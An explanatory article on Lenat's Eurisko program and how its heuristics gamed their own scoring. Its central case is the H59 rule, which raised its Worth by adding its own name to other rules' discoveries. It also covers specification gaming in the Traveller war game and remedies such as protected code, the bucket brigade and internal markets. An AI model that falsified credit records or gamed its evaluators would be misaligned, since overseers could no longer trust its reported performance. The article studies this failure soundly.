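# Eurisko: how a symbolic discovery program gamed its own scoring and a war game's rules

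## What was Eurisko, and how did it search?

Eurisko was a computer program that searched for new concepts and for new rules of thumb to guide its search. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University and a consultant to the Xerox research centre PARC, conceived it in 1976 and worked on it into the early 1980s. Two episodes bear on how a search program treats the rules that score it. In one, a rule that Eurisko had written gained almost the highest value in the program by listing itself as a discoverer of other rules' finds. In the other, fleets that Eurisko designed with Lenat's help won the national tournament of a science-fiction war game, Traveller, in 1981 and 1982 by using moves that the written rules allowed but the game's designers had not intended. Lenat's *EURISKO*, the main published account of the program, reports both episodes.

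Specification gaming means scoring well by the letter of a rule or objective while missing what its author meant. If a call centre pays its staff for each call they finish, some will hang up on difficult customers. Evaluator tampering means raising a score by changing the scoring process or its records rather than doing the task better, as when a call centre worker logs calls that nobody made. Eurisko's fleets seem at first to be a case of specification gaming, and its self-crediting rule a case of evaluator tampering.

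### AM, and why its finds dried up

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that an earlier program of Lenat's had reproduced one chosen result perfectly and could do nothing else. Lenat concluded that knowing the result in advance had made the task too easy, and he set out to build a program with no target result.

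*The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) reports that AM started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory and 243 heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb with conditions for when it applies and actions to take when it does. Each concept was a record with about twenty properties, most of them blank at the start. AM kept an agenda, which was a ranked list of small jobs, each with reasons for doing it. The program took the job with the best reasons, collected the heuristics that applied, and carried out their actions. These actions filled in blanks, added jobs to the agenda, or defined new concepts.

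One of AM's jobs was to find examples of equal sets. A heuristic tested random pairs of sets against the definition of equality, and almost all were unequal. This triggered another heuristic, which was to look for a more general version of any test that rarely succeeds. AM then cut parts out of the definition and got two weaker tests. One checked whether two sets have the same first element, and was of little use. The other checked whether they have the same length. From that test AM reached the natural numbers, arithmetic, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes).

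AM then produced far fewer good concepts. Lenat counted 125 of the first 200 it defined as acceptable, meaning that mathematicians already had a name for them and AM had made a non-trivial conjecture about them. Only 29 of the next 300 passed, so the share fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10. By then AM was defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even.

Lenat thought AM had moved too far from the subject of its heuristics, which was sets. When it worked on pairs of neighbouring primes, the nearest relevant heuristics were those for the union of sets, which it could reach only by tracing definitions back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition. He tested this by adding one heuristic by hand and restarting AM after its 200th concept. The new rule favoured conjectures that link a concept to the operations behind its definition, such as primes with multiplication rather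 than addition. AM then produced 220 poor concepts instead of 271 and lost two of the 29 good ones, which raised the hit rate from 9 to 11 per cent. Lenat inferred that a few tens of such rules would be needed to keep the rate at its early level, a long extrapolation from a gain of two points. After partly rebuilding AM and Eurisko at MIT, Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, attributed part of the problem to a heuristic whose products AM could not use to make further discoveries.

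A program that needs new heuristics when it enters a new field might discover them itself. Lenat (1983) wrote in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that Eurisko rested on the assumption that discovering useful heuristics is much the same kind of task as discovering useful mathematical concepts. Lenat and Brown recalled in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that adding the study of heuristics as one more field for AM to explore had seemed straightforward, but Lenat took about six years to get good results.

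### Units, slots and two kinds of worth

Eurisko kept a record, which Lenat called a unit, for each thing it dealt with. Each unit consisted of named slots, and each slot held a value, a list of values, or a short piece of code in Lisp, the programming language Lenat worked in. There were units for sets, weapons, the program's users and the kinds of slot. Heuristics also had units, and this was the decisive change from AM, because a heuristic that could alter a concept could now alter a heuristic, including itself. Lenat deliberately made no distinction between ordinary rules and rules about rules.

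For the Traveller game Lenat typed in 146 units by hand. One of them, EnergyGun, describes a type of weapon that a ship can carry. He made it on 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament, by editing the unit for nuclear missiles. Some of its slots looked like this after Eurisko had worked with it for a while:

| Slot | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | the classes to which energy guns belong |
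| Worth | 100 (at first 500) | how useful energy guns are to a ship |
| MyWorth | 400 (at first 500) | how useful this unit has been to Eurisko |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | of nine weapons examined, one was an energy gun |
| MyCreator | DLenat | the person who typed in the unit, or the heuristic that made it |

The prefix "My" marks a slot that describes the unit itself. MyCreator names whoever or whatever made the unit, whereas a slot called Creator would name the inventor of the energy gun. As Eurisko ran, more and more units had a heuristic's name in their MyCreator slot.

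EnergyGun's Worth and MyWorth scores, which both run from 0 to 1000, fell for different reasons. Over many tens of simulated fleet battles, Eurisko found that a ship could carry enough armour to be safe from energy guns. Almost every ship then had such armour, so ships that relied on energy guns lost, and EnergyGun's Worth fell from 500 to 100. MyWorth is closer to a measure of return on effort. It reflects how compact a unit is, how little computing time it has wasted, and how many interesting analogies and fruitful modifications it has produced. Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons, with little result, so MyWorth fell from 500 to 400.

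The losses also led Eurisko to a new rule, that a weapon which cannot hit at all at one range is probably not worth carrying in large numbers. Lenat thought the rule was good but noted that Eurisko had reached it by mistake. Energy guns do fail at long range, but they had lost because of armour, and a falling score does not record the cause of a loss.

Heuristics have no counterpart outside the program, and Lenat calls their score simply Worth. Other heuristics could raise or lower it. One in the 1982 paper applies to tests that rarely succeed. It cuts the test's Worth by 10 per cent, halves the Worth of its narrower versions and raises the Worth of its broader versions by 20 per cent. When several heuristics applied to a job, Eurisko preferred the one with the highest Worth, other things being equal. The scores that directed Eurisko's effort were stored in ordinary slots, so the heuristics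 they ranked could also change them.

### Topics, tasks and heuristics

Eurisko ran three loops, one inside another, and each had the same form: select something, work on it, review what happened.

The outermost loop selected a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for minutes or, rarely, days of computing time. Unlike AM, which had a single agenda, Eurisko gave each topic its own, because Lenat thought that research fields go through long dull stretches between bursts of discovery, and that a program that leaves a topic during a dull stretch will make only superficial discoveries. When a heuristic proposed a new task, Eurisko followed links from the task's concept to more general concepts until it reached a topic, then added the task to that topic's agenda. A task about palindromes, for example, was listed under both number theory and aesthetics.

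Within a topic, the middle loop selected a task. Eurisko rechecked the reasons for the task at the top of the agenda and revised its rating. If the rating fell below that of the next task, Eurisko moved the task down to its new place and rechecked the new top task. It didn't need to re-rate the whole agenda, because reasons stopped applying far more often than new ones appeared, so ratings almost never rose. The fleet battles began as one of these tasks. The unit for playing a Traveller battle had no examples, so a general heuristic added a task to the games agenda to find some. When Eurisko reached that task, it designed fleets and ran battles between them.

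The innermost loop selected heuristics for the task. It considered only those attached to the current concept or its generalisations, which were a small part of the total. Each heuristic had a slot called IfPotentiallyRelevant, which held a quick test of whether it might be relevant, and another called IfTrulyRelevant, which held a slower test of whether it was. If the heuristic passed both and time and memory allowed, Eurisko carried out the actions stored in its further slots, which could define concepts, add tasks or print a message.

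After each heuristic, Eurisko recorded the time and space it had used and the units it had created. After a whole task, it also checked how many heuristics had succeeded, whether the user was still likely to be interested, and whether the reasons for the task still held. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, together with new tasks that might help it succeed. These reviews provided the data for credit assignment, which means deciding which earlier rules deserve reward or blame for a result.

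Lenat also stored the loops as units. He originally wanted the program to improve its own control code, but he reports that every such attempt ended in bugs. Storing the loops this way was useful in other ways. For instance, Eurisko could catch rules whose quick test had come to take longer to run than their slow one.

### One heuristic rewrites another

Lenat gives an example of Eurisko modifying a heuristic, H12, which had been used often. Under another heuristic, an operator that has often been used successfully is worth generalising. Since heuristics are a kind of operator, this one applied to H12 and added the task of finding generalisations of H12 to an agenda. When Eurisko reached the task, one of the heuristics that fired found that the conditions in H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot were joined by AND. It replaced the AND with OR, creating a variant, H12'.

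Replacing AND with OR made H12' more general than H12, since "A or B" holds more often than "A and B", but the new heuristic was worthless. It passed its quick test much more often than H12 had, but passed the slower test no more often, so all the extra passes were false alarms. The quick test also took about as long as before. Eurisko deleted H12' and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented H12' if it had existed earlier. One forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another forbade generalising the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, which holds the quick test, and a third forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these bans were bound to be too broad, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it worked. The ban on replacing AND with OR survived, as did a variant of the ban on generalising the quick test.

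The 1982 paper describes a similar case with a worse outcome. Eurisko weakened the AND in a different heuristic, H13, so that only the first of its two conditions counted. The mutant fired when it should not have, adding so many new tasks and concepts to the system that another heuristic responded by removing the mutant.

Changing an AND expression carries a further risk, because AND has two uses in Lisp. It can mean that two conditions must both hold, or that the second is safe to check only if the first is true. In a run on circuit design, Eurisko removed the conditions that kept a test inside the edges of a grid. The test then treated the right-hand and left-hand edges as neighbours, and Eurisko designed a remarkably small memory cell that Lenat found works if it is built on a Möbius strip.

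### Why small slots helped

In the first years, almost every attempt to have heuristics modify heuristics gave useless results. Lenat came to think the explanation lay in why AM had succeeded. AM defined each concept in a few lines of Lisp and created new concepts by changing those lines. For example, its definition of a set of sets checks that a thing is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp suits mathematics so well that many useful concepts are short expressions in it, and a small change to one often produces another.

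Heuristics were harder to modify because each had one large block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and many of the blocks were more than a page long. A random change to a page of code nearly always breaks it, because the program making the change has no information about what each line does. To fix this, Lenat looked for code that many heuristics had in common and gave it its own slot. For example, many heuristics ended by printing a message, so he moved those messages into a new slot called ThenFinallyPrint. As he repeated this, the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the general-purpose blocks for conditions and actions disappeared.

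The name of a slot now indicated to Eurisko the format and purpose of the code inside, and roughly how long it should run. Changing one such piece of code usually produced a rule that still ran and differed from the old one in a specific way. Eurisko also learned to create new kinds of slot, on average one for every seven heuristics it found. Haase considered this close fit between a representation's form and its meaning the main lesson of the project.

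H13, the heuristic from the 1982 paper, recommends making narrower versions of anything that is only occasionally useful. Eurisko once applied H13 to H13 itself and produced 298 new heuristics. Two were potentially better than the original, four were no different from it, 180 did the same thing in fewer situations, 107 would practically never fire, and five were harmful. Lenat then ran the experiment again with four heuristics that Eurisko had written the first time and rated most highly. This time it made 39 variants in 9 minutes of computing time, compared with 34 minutes for the first run. The second run avoided most of the pointless variants and still found the two good ones, but it also produced four harmful ones, which Lenat could keep out only by adding pruning rules by hand.

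### A symbolic program

Lenat applied Eurisko to eight domains: elementary mathematics (sets and numbers), programming in Lisp, fleets for Traveller, other games, simulated evolution of animals, three-dimensional microchips, heuristics themselves, and new kinds of slot.

Eurisko was a symbolic program. It searched through named expressions, and a person could open and read any unit. It made new heuristics through edits, such as swapping a connective, dropping a condition, or copying a unit and changing one slot. It had no neural network, and nobody trained it by fitting numerical weights to data. The code has outlived the project. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, white-flame announced finding both programs in public archives.

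Eurisko also used numbers and chance in its search. The Rarity slot held a tally, and heuristics could check such tallies before deciding whether a concept needed broadening. A unit's Worth rose or fell with its results. These numbers influenced which units got attention and which survived. Eurisko made some of its edits at random, but the edits worked on symbols, so when one produced a rule with a suspiciously high score, Lenat could read the rule to see what it did.

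## How did one heuristic take credit for the others' discoveries?

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote. Its Worth quickly rose almost to the maximum, which Lenat gives as 999. He and his colleagues were excited, but when they examined the rule they could not see what it was doing so well. After monitoring it carefully, they found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers. It was a parasitic heuristic, meaning one that gains Worth from discoveries to which it contributed nothing. Lenat eventually stopped it with a small block of code that heuristics could not change.

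Johnson, who interviewed Lenat for his 1984 article, tells the story a little differently. He writes that Lenat noticed during one run that the Worth of a newly discovered heuristic kept rising. The heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots. Johnson does not give the heuristic's number, but he is almost certainly describing H59.

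Lenat says the heuristic put its name on conjectures as Eurisko made them, while Johnson says it went back over a pool of concepts and put its name on those. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Eurisko stored each conjecture as a unit with its own Worth, so a conjecture was one kind of concept.

The accounts also differ on what happened to the real discoverer's name. Lenat's phrase "one of the discoverers" implies that H59 added its name to a list. A MyCreator slot is for the name of the unit's maker, so a heuristic that wrote its own name there may have replaced the real one. Replacing the name would also have taken the reward away from the heuristic that did the work. Lenat's version is safer to rely on because he watched the rule run and published his account first.

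### How a heuristic signed its work

Neither Lenat nor Johnson explains how a heuristic received credit. Part of the answer is in the logs of Eurisko's runs in Lenat's old Stanford files, which were password-protected until his death, according to white-flame. Lenat (1981) recorded one log in the early hours of 20 March 1981, when Eurisko was working on simple number concepts with just over a dozen heuristics.

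The unit for perfect squares had no examples, so a heuristic called H7 added a task to the agenda to find some. The entry for this task contained five things:

- a priority, 825
- the unit to work on
- the slot to fill
- the reason for the task
- the tag "CreditTo H7"

Eurisko could not fill the slot until it had squared some numbers. H10 therefore proposed a task to do that, tagged "CreditTo H10". Once Eurisko had 200 results, it went back to the original task, still under H7's name, and recorded them as perfect squares.

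Some tasks listed several heuristics for credit. The heuristic H1 proposed narrower versions of any operation with a few good results and many poor ones. When Eurisko took up one of H1's proposals, another heuristic, H5, chose which slots to edit and added a new task for each. H5 tagged these tasks "CreditTo H5 H1" by copying the list of names from the current task and putting its own name at the front. A unit that came out of a long chain of tasks could therefore have many heuristics listed for credit.

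Each heuristic wrote these tags itself. The code in H1's ThenAddToAgenda slot, which held the instructions for adding tasks, included the name "H1" as a fixed word, and the same slot in H5 included "H5". The code did not check that the name in the tag matched the heuristic that was running.

Lenat kept such records within the heuristics' reach so that heuristics could look for patterns in them, such as a regularity in all the units that one person had entered, or in all of a new heuristic's attempts to create examples. But a heuristic that could read the records could also change them. What H59 did was evaluator tampering because, as Lenat describes it, H59 falsified the records that Eurisko used to work out which heuristics deserved reward, rather than writing a larger number into its own Worth slot.

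### What edits did to the names

Eurisko could also edit the slots that held the names. Early in the 20 March run, H1 met its own condition, because it too had a few good results and many poor ones, so it proposed narrower versions of itself. Eurisko made copies of H1, named H1-1, H1-2 and so on, and changed one slot in each. A typical edit lowered a number, dropped some words from a description, or swapped one term in the code, sometimes a heuristic's name, for a related term.

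One of these edits changed a CreditTo tag. At the 153rd task, Eurisko edited the ThenAddToAgenda slot of the copy that became H1-11, and the tag in the new code credited H1-2. (Eurisko's one-line summary of the edit has H1-4 instead, but the code printed below it has H1-2.) At the 357th task, Eurisko took up a proposal to make narrower versions of H5, and the proposal's tag credited H1-2. The proposal almost certainly came from H1-11, because it rested on Conjecture 19 and Eurisko numbered the copies' conjectures in order, with Conjecture 20 for H1-12 and Conjecture 21 for H1-13.

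H1-2 had the opposite problem. Its proposals were credited to H1. Most copies of H1 tagged their proposals with their own names, evidently because Eurisko updated the name when it made a copy. But Eurisko left the old name in the slot it had just edited, and in H1-2 that slot contained the tag. The same happened to H1-14. Eurisko edited this slot in three copies of H1, and in all three the credit went to the wrong heuristic.

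Random edits could therefore send credit to the wrong place, and they did so within a single run. Unlike H59, however, none of the three copies put its own name on another heuristic's work or looked for valuable finds to claim. A rule like H59 needs a test for high Worth and an action that writes its own name on an existing unit. Much of this already existed, since H1's conditions included such a test and writing a name into a tag was routine.

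The claim that H59 arose from edits of this sort is an inference, since Lenat does not say which change produced it. H59 also does not appear in the 20 March log, where the heuristics that Eurisko made have names like H1-11 rather than a plain number.

### What a high Worth was good for

A high Worth gave a heuristic more of Eurisko's time. H1's code set the priority of each task it proposed by averaging H1's Worth with that of the unit to be studied. When H1 proposed work on H5, for example, H1's Worth was about 713 and H5's was 706, so the task got a priority of 709. H1's Worth also helped determine the starting Worth of its conjectures. A heuristic that had gained Worth through false credit would therefore also have had its later proposals ranked higher.

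Lenat (1981) recorded another run on 29 March, in which Eurisko changed a Worth directly. It copied H19, a heuristic for deleting duplicate units, and raised the copy's Worth from 150 to 814. Eurisko destroyed the copy at once because it matched an existing unit in all the slots that define a unit. Worth is not one of those slots, so the false score did not trigger the deletion.

By then the new Worth had already affected the agenda. After creating a heuristic, Eurisko normally added a task to find uses for it. This task was rated 426 for the copies of H19 with a Worth of 150, but 758 for the copy whose Worth had been edited to 814, even though that copy had not yet done anything. The higher-rated task stayed on the agenda after the copy was gone. Both ratings equal the average of the copy's Worth and 702, which was apparently the Worth of H4, the heuristic that proposed such tasks.

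### Blame followed the same names

Eurisko used the names to assign blame as well. Lenat interrupted the 20 March run after the 118th task and printed the code of H2, whose short description was "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". H2 was meant to run after any task that had created new units, and it worked in four steps:

1. It looked up the new units' creators in a slot called Creditors.
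2. It picked out creators that had a certain number of recorded uses and whose products had all led to nothing.
3. It checked whether the Worth of such a creator was 175 or less.
4. If so, it applied a set of "hindsight" rules to the creator, evidently to learn something from the failure, and then deleted it.

This procedure is only as reliable as the names in the Creditors slot. If H1-11's proposals had led to nothing but junk, H2 would have found H1-2 listed as the creator. H1-11 would have gone unpenalized, and H1-2 could have lost its place because of another heuristic's failures.

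H59 put its name only on conjectures that already had a high Worth, so its name would seldom have appeared on a bad unit. Under this system, it collected rewards and avoided nearly all the blame. This follows from H2's code, but nobody recorded it happening. Eurisko had no recorded uses of H2 at that point, and H2 deleted nothing in the rest of the run.

### A worked illustration

A small calculation, with invented numbers and an invented reward rule, shows how quickly a rule like H59 can gain Worth. Heuristics A, B and C each make one discovery per round and put their names only on their own discoveries. Heuristic S discovers nothing but adds its name to every good discovery the others make. All four start with a Worth of 500. Each heuristic named on a good discovery gains 40 points, and each one named on a poor discovery loses 20. In each round, two of the three discoveries are good.

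| Round | Good finds by | Poor find by | A | B | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | A, B | C | 540 | 540 | 480 | 580 |
| 2 | A, C | B | 580 | 520 | 520 | 660 |
| 3 | B, C | A | 560 | 560 | 560 | 740 |
| 4 | A, B | C | 600 | 600 | 540 | 820 |
| 5 | A, C | B | 640 | 580 | 580 | 900 |
| 6 | B, C | A | 620 | 620 | 620 | 980 |

S leads after one round and is close to the maximum after six. A, B and C gain an average of 20 points per round, because each loses points for its own failures. S gains 80, because it is rewarded for every heuristic's successes and loses no points for failures. Its advantage grows with the number of other heuristics. With thirty heuristics like A, B and C instead of three, S would gain 800 points per round and reach the maximum in the first.

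S's advantage grows when good finds are rare. Suppose only one find in five is good, which is about the rate at which H1 judged an operation worth narrowing. A, B and C then lose 8 points per round on average, while S still gains 24. S reaches the maximum after 21 rounds. After 41 rounds, A, B and C have fallen below 175, and a program that deleted heuristics at that level would delete all three, although only they had found anything.

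Splitting the reward among the heuristics named on a find does not solve the problem. If A and S each get 20 points for a find that A made, after six rounds A, B and C have 540 points each and S has 740. S's score rises more slowly, but the heuristic that made the find now loses half its reward to S.

S harms the search because of how Eurisko used Worth. Suppose Eurisko has time to run only three of the four heuristics in each round and prefers those with the highest Worth. From the second round on, S always gets one of the three turns, so the search makes two finds per round instead of three. Eurisko also tried to make new versions of heuristics that had often succeeded, and S would look like the most successful one. If two copies of S gained Worth in the same way, S and its copies would take every turn and the search would find nothing more. Lenat gives no figures for how much H59 harmed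 a real run, and mentions only the time that he and his colleagues spent puzzling over it.

### Heuristics that acted on themselves

H59 was one of several failures that came from letting heuristics work on heuristics. Lenat thought another was even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and the purge ended when Eurisko happened to eliminate it among the first.

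The order was a matter of luck. If Eurisko had left this heuristic until last, it would have lost every heuristic it had discovered. Nothing in Lenat's description suggests that either this rule or H59 contained any aim to survive, though H59 can look as if it was trying to get ahead. H59 lasted because its action happened to raise the score that kept heuristics in use, while this rule disappeared because its action happened to apply to itself.

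Johnson reports that Eurisko also sometimes produced a mutant heuristic that did little more than trigger itself repeatedly, which put the program into an infinite loop. The 20 March log records a related failure, in which H1 and its copies multiplied until they had nearly filled the computer's memory.

The problem began when H1 proposed narrower versions of itself and Eurisko made five copies. Most of the edits did not change what the copies did. One edit changed only the setting that controlled when a message appeared on the screen. When Eurisko returned to H1 at the 137th task, H1 and all five copies fired, and each proposed more versions of H1. Eighty tasks later there were 42 copies.

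Eurisko then turned to H5. Judging by the numbers on their conjectures, 42 of the 43 versions of H1 proposed making narrower versions of H5. As Eurisko worked through these proposals, it made copies of H5, which also began to fire together. Towards the end of the run, it printed about twenty separate plans for a single task.

H1's Worth rose from 705 to 713 while Eurisko was making most of these copies. The log does not include the step that raised it, but if heuristics gained Worth for the units they helped to create, H1 was earning credit for the copies. When Lenat checked the totals at the end, Eurisko had made 127 new units and had 389 tasks waiting, with two pages of memory left.

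## Why was false credit hard to prevent, and what prevents it?

Deleting H59 would have helped only until Eurisko wrote another rule like it. Lenat wanted to prevent this whole kind of trick but found that particularly difficult. He explains that the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included any safeguard he put there.

If Lenat had added a heuristic that removed a rule's name from any discovery the rule had not made, this guard would have been a unit like any other. Eurisko could have edited its conditions, as it did with H12 and H13, so that it stopped firing. Another heuristic could have lowered the guard's Worth, since a guard makes no discoveries, or deleted it as unproductive. Ordinary edits could have disabled the guard at any time, even if no rule targeted it. The next rule like H59 would then have gained Worth and run more often. A second guard to protect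 the first would have had the same weakness.

Lenat finally put a small amount of code in what he called a "meta-level", which the rest of the system could not modify. This went against his own design, which had no barrier between rules and rules about rules. Eurisko had by then grouped the heuristics that could work on other heuristics, and it kept the grouping because they took much longer to run on heuristics than on ordinary concepts. But the grouping was only a label, and the heuristics in it could still be modified, unlike the code in the meta-level.

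Lenat does not say which functions he moved there. Protecting the code that calculates Worth would not have been enough to stop H59, because that code would still have used the forged list of discoverers and rewarded H59. The list and the code that writes names into it would also have needed protection.

### What the protected level cost

Lenat gave up no working ability when he froze some of Eurisko's control code, because the program had never managed to improve its control code.

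Scoring was harder to protect because heuristics did much of it as part of their normal work, so a ban on writing to Worth slots would have blocked legitimate scoring too. In *Comparative Ecology*, a paper on evolving systems and markets, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler (1988) argue that a frozen level keeps out parasites only if it contains everything that assigns value. Eurisko would then be unable to change a major part of its initial design and would lose much of the flexibility that set it apart from AM. They report that Lenat limited parasites and infinite loops partly by freezing certain heuristics and partly by tuning sets of heuristics by hand.

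A frozen evaluator is especially limiting for a program meant to invent concepts. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that a fixed evaluator often cannot measure a new concept's full value, because some of that value lies in problems that nobody could state before the concept existed. For example, most of the value of AM's test for sets of the same length came from the arithmetic that AM later built on it.

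Lenat could still change Eurisko's protected code. Miller and Drexler point out that he revised the protected heuristics according to the behaviour they encouraged, and gave computers to the versions of Eurisko he thought most promising. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar point to Schmidhuber's *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), that Eurisko's success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive heuristics by hand. No heuristic could edit that person's judgement, but this safeguard works only if the person can recognise a parasite, and Lenat and his colleagues at first took H59 for a great success.

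### Unearned credit without forgery

Protected records can stop evaluator tampering. They cannot stop a heuristic from earning credit it does not deserve through channels that the program allows.

Suppose that protected code logs which heuristics run during each task, and that all of them gain Worth if the task leads to a good find. No heuristic can edit the log, so a rule like H59 gains nothing by putting its name on other rules' work. Suppose also that a hypothetical heuristic, P, applies to every task with a priority above 700 and tidies the spacing in the task's description. P runs during most of the tasks that lead to good finds, and the log correctly lists it each time. Its Worth therefore climbs towards the maximum without any tampering, even though Eurisko would have made all those finds without it.

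The log records which heuristics took part, but fair credit depends on what would have happened without each one. A program could test this by repeating the task with one heuristic left out at a time. A task that used 30 heuristics would need 30 extra runs. The test also fails when either of two heuristics would have been enough for the discovery, because leaving out just one changes nothing and neither gets credit.

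Two heuristics can also raise each other's scores. Miller and Drexler consider a program in which heuristics cannot reward themselves. Suppose one heuristic, J, scores others and tends to score R highly. If a variant of R happens to send some of its gains to J, J gains influence and its high scores for R count for more, even though J scores R the same way as before. Miller and Drexler call this a kickback. It requires no plan, because variants of R that send gains to J will outlast variants that don't.

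They say these problems arose because a heuristic in Eurisko could create value from nothing, which left the other heuristics with less computing time.

### The bucket brigade

One way to discourage empty claims is to make a rule give up some of its credit to act, and let it earn that credit back only when other rules use its work. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, used this idea in his classifier systems, which are programs made up of simple rules, each with a condition and an action. The rules post messages on a shared board, and a rule can act when a message matches its condition. A rule's credit is recorded as its strength, which plays much the same role as Worth did in Eurisko.

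Rules that match a message bid a share of their strength for the right to act. A winning rule gives the amount it bid to the rule that posted the message, then posts its own message. When the system does something useful, the rules active at that moment receive a reward from outside. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire.

Suppose rule A responds to an outside signal, rule B responds to A's message, and rule C responds to B's message and completes the job, which earns a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids 10 per cent of it. A's bid leaves the system because no other rule posted the signal A used.

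| Pass | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| After many passes | 500 | 500 | 500 |

On the first pass, C pays 10 to B and receives 50. On the second, C's bid has risen to 14, so B receives 14 and pays 10 to A. A makes its first gain on the third pass. All three strengths level off near 500, where each rule pays and receives 50.

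H59's method of adding its name to a finished result would fail here, because credit goes only to a rule whose message another rule used. But the credit moves back only one rule per pass, so the first rule in a chain of 100 gets none until the hundredth pass. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) addresses this problem of long sequences of rules between rewards. The problem matters more in systems that, like Eurisko, use ratings of their rules to decide which ones to modify.

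The bucket brigade also credits every rule that is active when the reward arrives, whether or not the rule helped earn it. Suppose a fourth rule, F, responds to the same message from B as C does, but contributes nothing. F and C each pay 10 and split the reward of 50, so each gains 15 on the first pass. Even if F interferes and cuts the reward to 30, each still gains 5. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), Eric Baum and Igor Durdanovic of the NEC Research Institute describe this kind of free riding in Holland's systems. They explain that any rule can profit by being active when the reward comes in, even if its action harms the system. They add that classifier systems rarely keep stable chains of more than a few rules.

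In another 1988 paper, *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler argue that rules should be able to negotiate their shares of credit rather than follow a fixed formula. They quote Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who asked in 1961 whether, if a task such as winning a chess game involves a million decisions, each should get a millionth of the credit. They expected simple formulas like the bucket brigade to work at first, until competition favoured rules that negotiated shares closer to each party's contribution.

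### A market inside Eurisko

*Comparative Ecology* applies the idea of a market to Eurisko. Under Miller and Drexler's proposal, a heuristic would charge its users enough to cover its computing costs, plus a royalty for the heuristics that had created it. Several creators would split the royalty under a contract made in advance. Heuristics could transfer money but not create it.

Rules that only reward each other would then run out of money. Suppose J and R start with 100 units each, and each spends 5 per round on computing time. Payments between them don't change their combined total, so they will have nothing left after 20 rounds unless they receive money from elsewhere. P, the heuristic that tidied spacing, would also run out, because no other heuristic would benefit from paying for its service.

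New money would come from a funder outside the system, who would pay only for final results. Heuristics that judge other heuristics could act as investors, and those that backed the wrong work would lose money. The heuristics could not change the funder's criteria, much as they could not change Lenat's protected code, but the methods for judging unfinished work could still change, which answers Miller and Drexler's main objection to the frozen level.

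The proposal still depends on a protected core that prevents heuristics from forging money or taking what belongs to others. Miller and Drexler expected the computer to enforce both rules absolutely. They also wanted names that nobody could forge, so that a heuristic could not sell its work under another's name. Unforgeable names alone would not have stopped H59, which put its own name on other heuristics' work. The rule against taking others' property would have stopped it, provided that only the owner of a conjecture could change its list of discoverers.

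A heuristic could still commit fraud by selling a worthless result to a buyer that overestimated it. Banning all fraud would require the system to understand every promise one program can make to another. Miller and Drexler expected careful buyers to drive out most cheats over time. They considered true public goods, which benefit heuristics that have not paid for them, an intractable problem for a market. They presented much of their analysis as hypotheses for experiments to test.

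### The Hayek machine

Baum and Durdanovic ran such experiments with a program called Hayek. They cite Miller and Drexler's work and name Eurisko and Holland's classifier systems as learning systems that do not enforce property rights.

Hayek is a collection of small programs, which Baum and Durdanovic call agents, each with its own wealth. The agents compete to act on a problem, such as a set of coloured blocks. At any time, one agent owns the whole problem, and only the owner can act on it. Each turn is an auction:

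1. Every agent works out what it would do and estimates the value of the result.
2. It bids that estimate, or all its wealth if the estimate is higher.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner and carries out its actions.
4. It keeps any reward that its actions bring in and receives the winning bid in the next auction.

An owner can avoid selling by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Successful agents create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting money and take a share of their profits, typically a tenth. Each agent also pays a small tax on the computing it uses. Hayek removes agents whose wealth falls below their starting money.

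F, the free rider from the classifier system, does worse under these rules. Suppose C can finish a job worth 50 and bids 45 for the problem. To own the problem when the reward is due, F has to bid more, say 46. F loses 1 if it does nothing and C buys the problem for 45, or 16 if it does damage and the next buyer offers only 30. Baum and Durdanovic argue that when everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary and agents cannot create money, a new agent can profit only by increasing the total reward from outside.

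This assumes that agents make only profitable trades. Hayek's agents began as random code, and many bid badly. If another agent wrongly bid 60 for the problem that F had bought for 46, F would gain 14 without doing any useful work. The overbidder would lose money and soon disappear. Free riding is therefore still possible in Hayek, but only while some agents overpay.

Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek mainly on Blocks World, a standard problem in which a program must move blocks one at a time. In their version, Hayek had to copy the sequence of colours in one stack using the blocks in three others. It received a reward only after it had copied the whole stack and signalled that it was done. Some runs had a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct.

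| Method | Counting function supplied? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek, best run | Yes | almost 90 per cent of 200-block goals |
| Hayek | No | goals of about 50 blocks |
| Hayek, with the auction winner drawn by lottery | Yes, in some runs | never more than 6 blocks |
| Neural network, on an easier version | Yes | goals of up to about 8 blocks |
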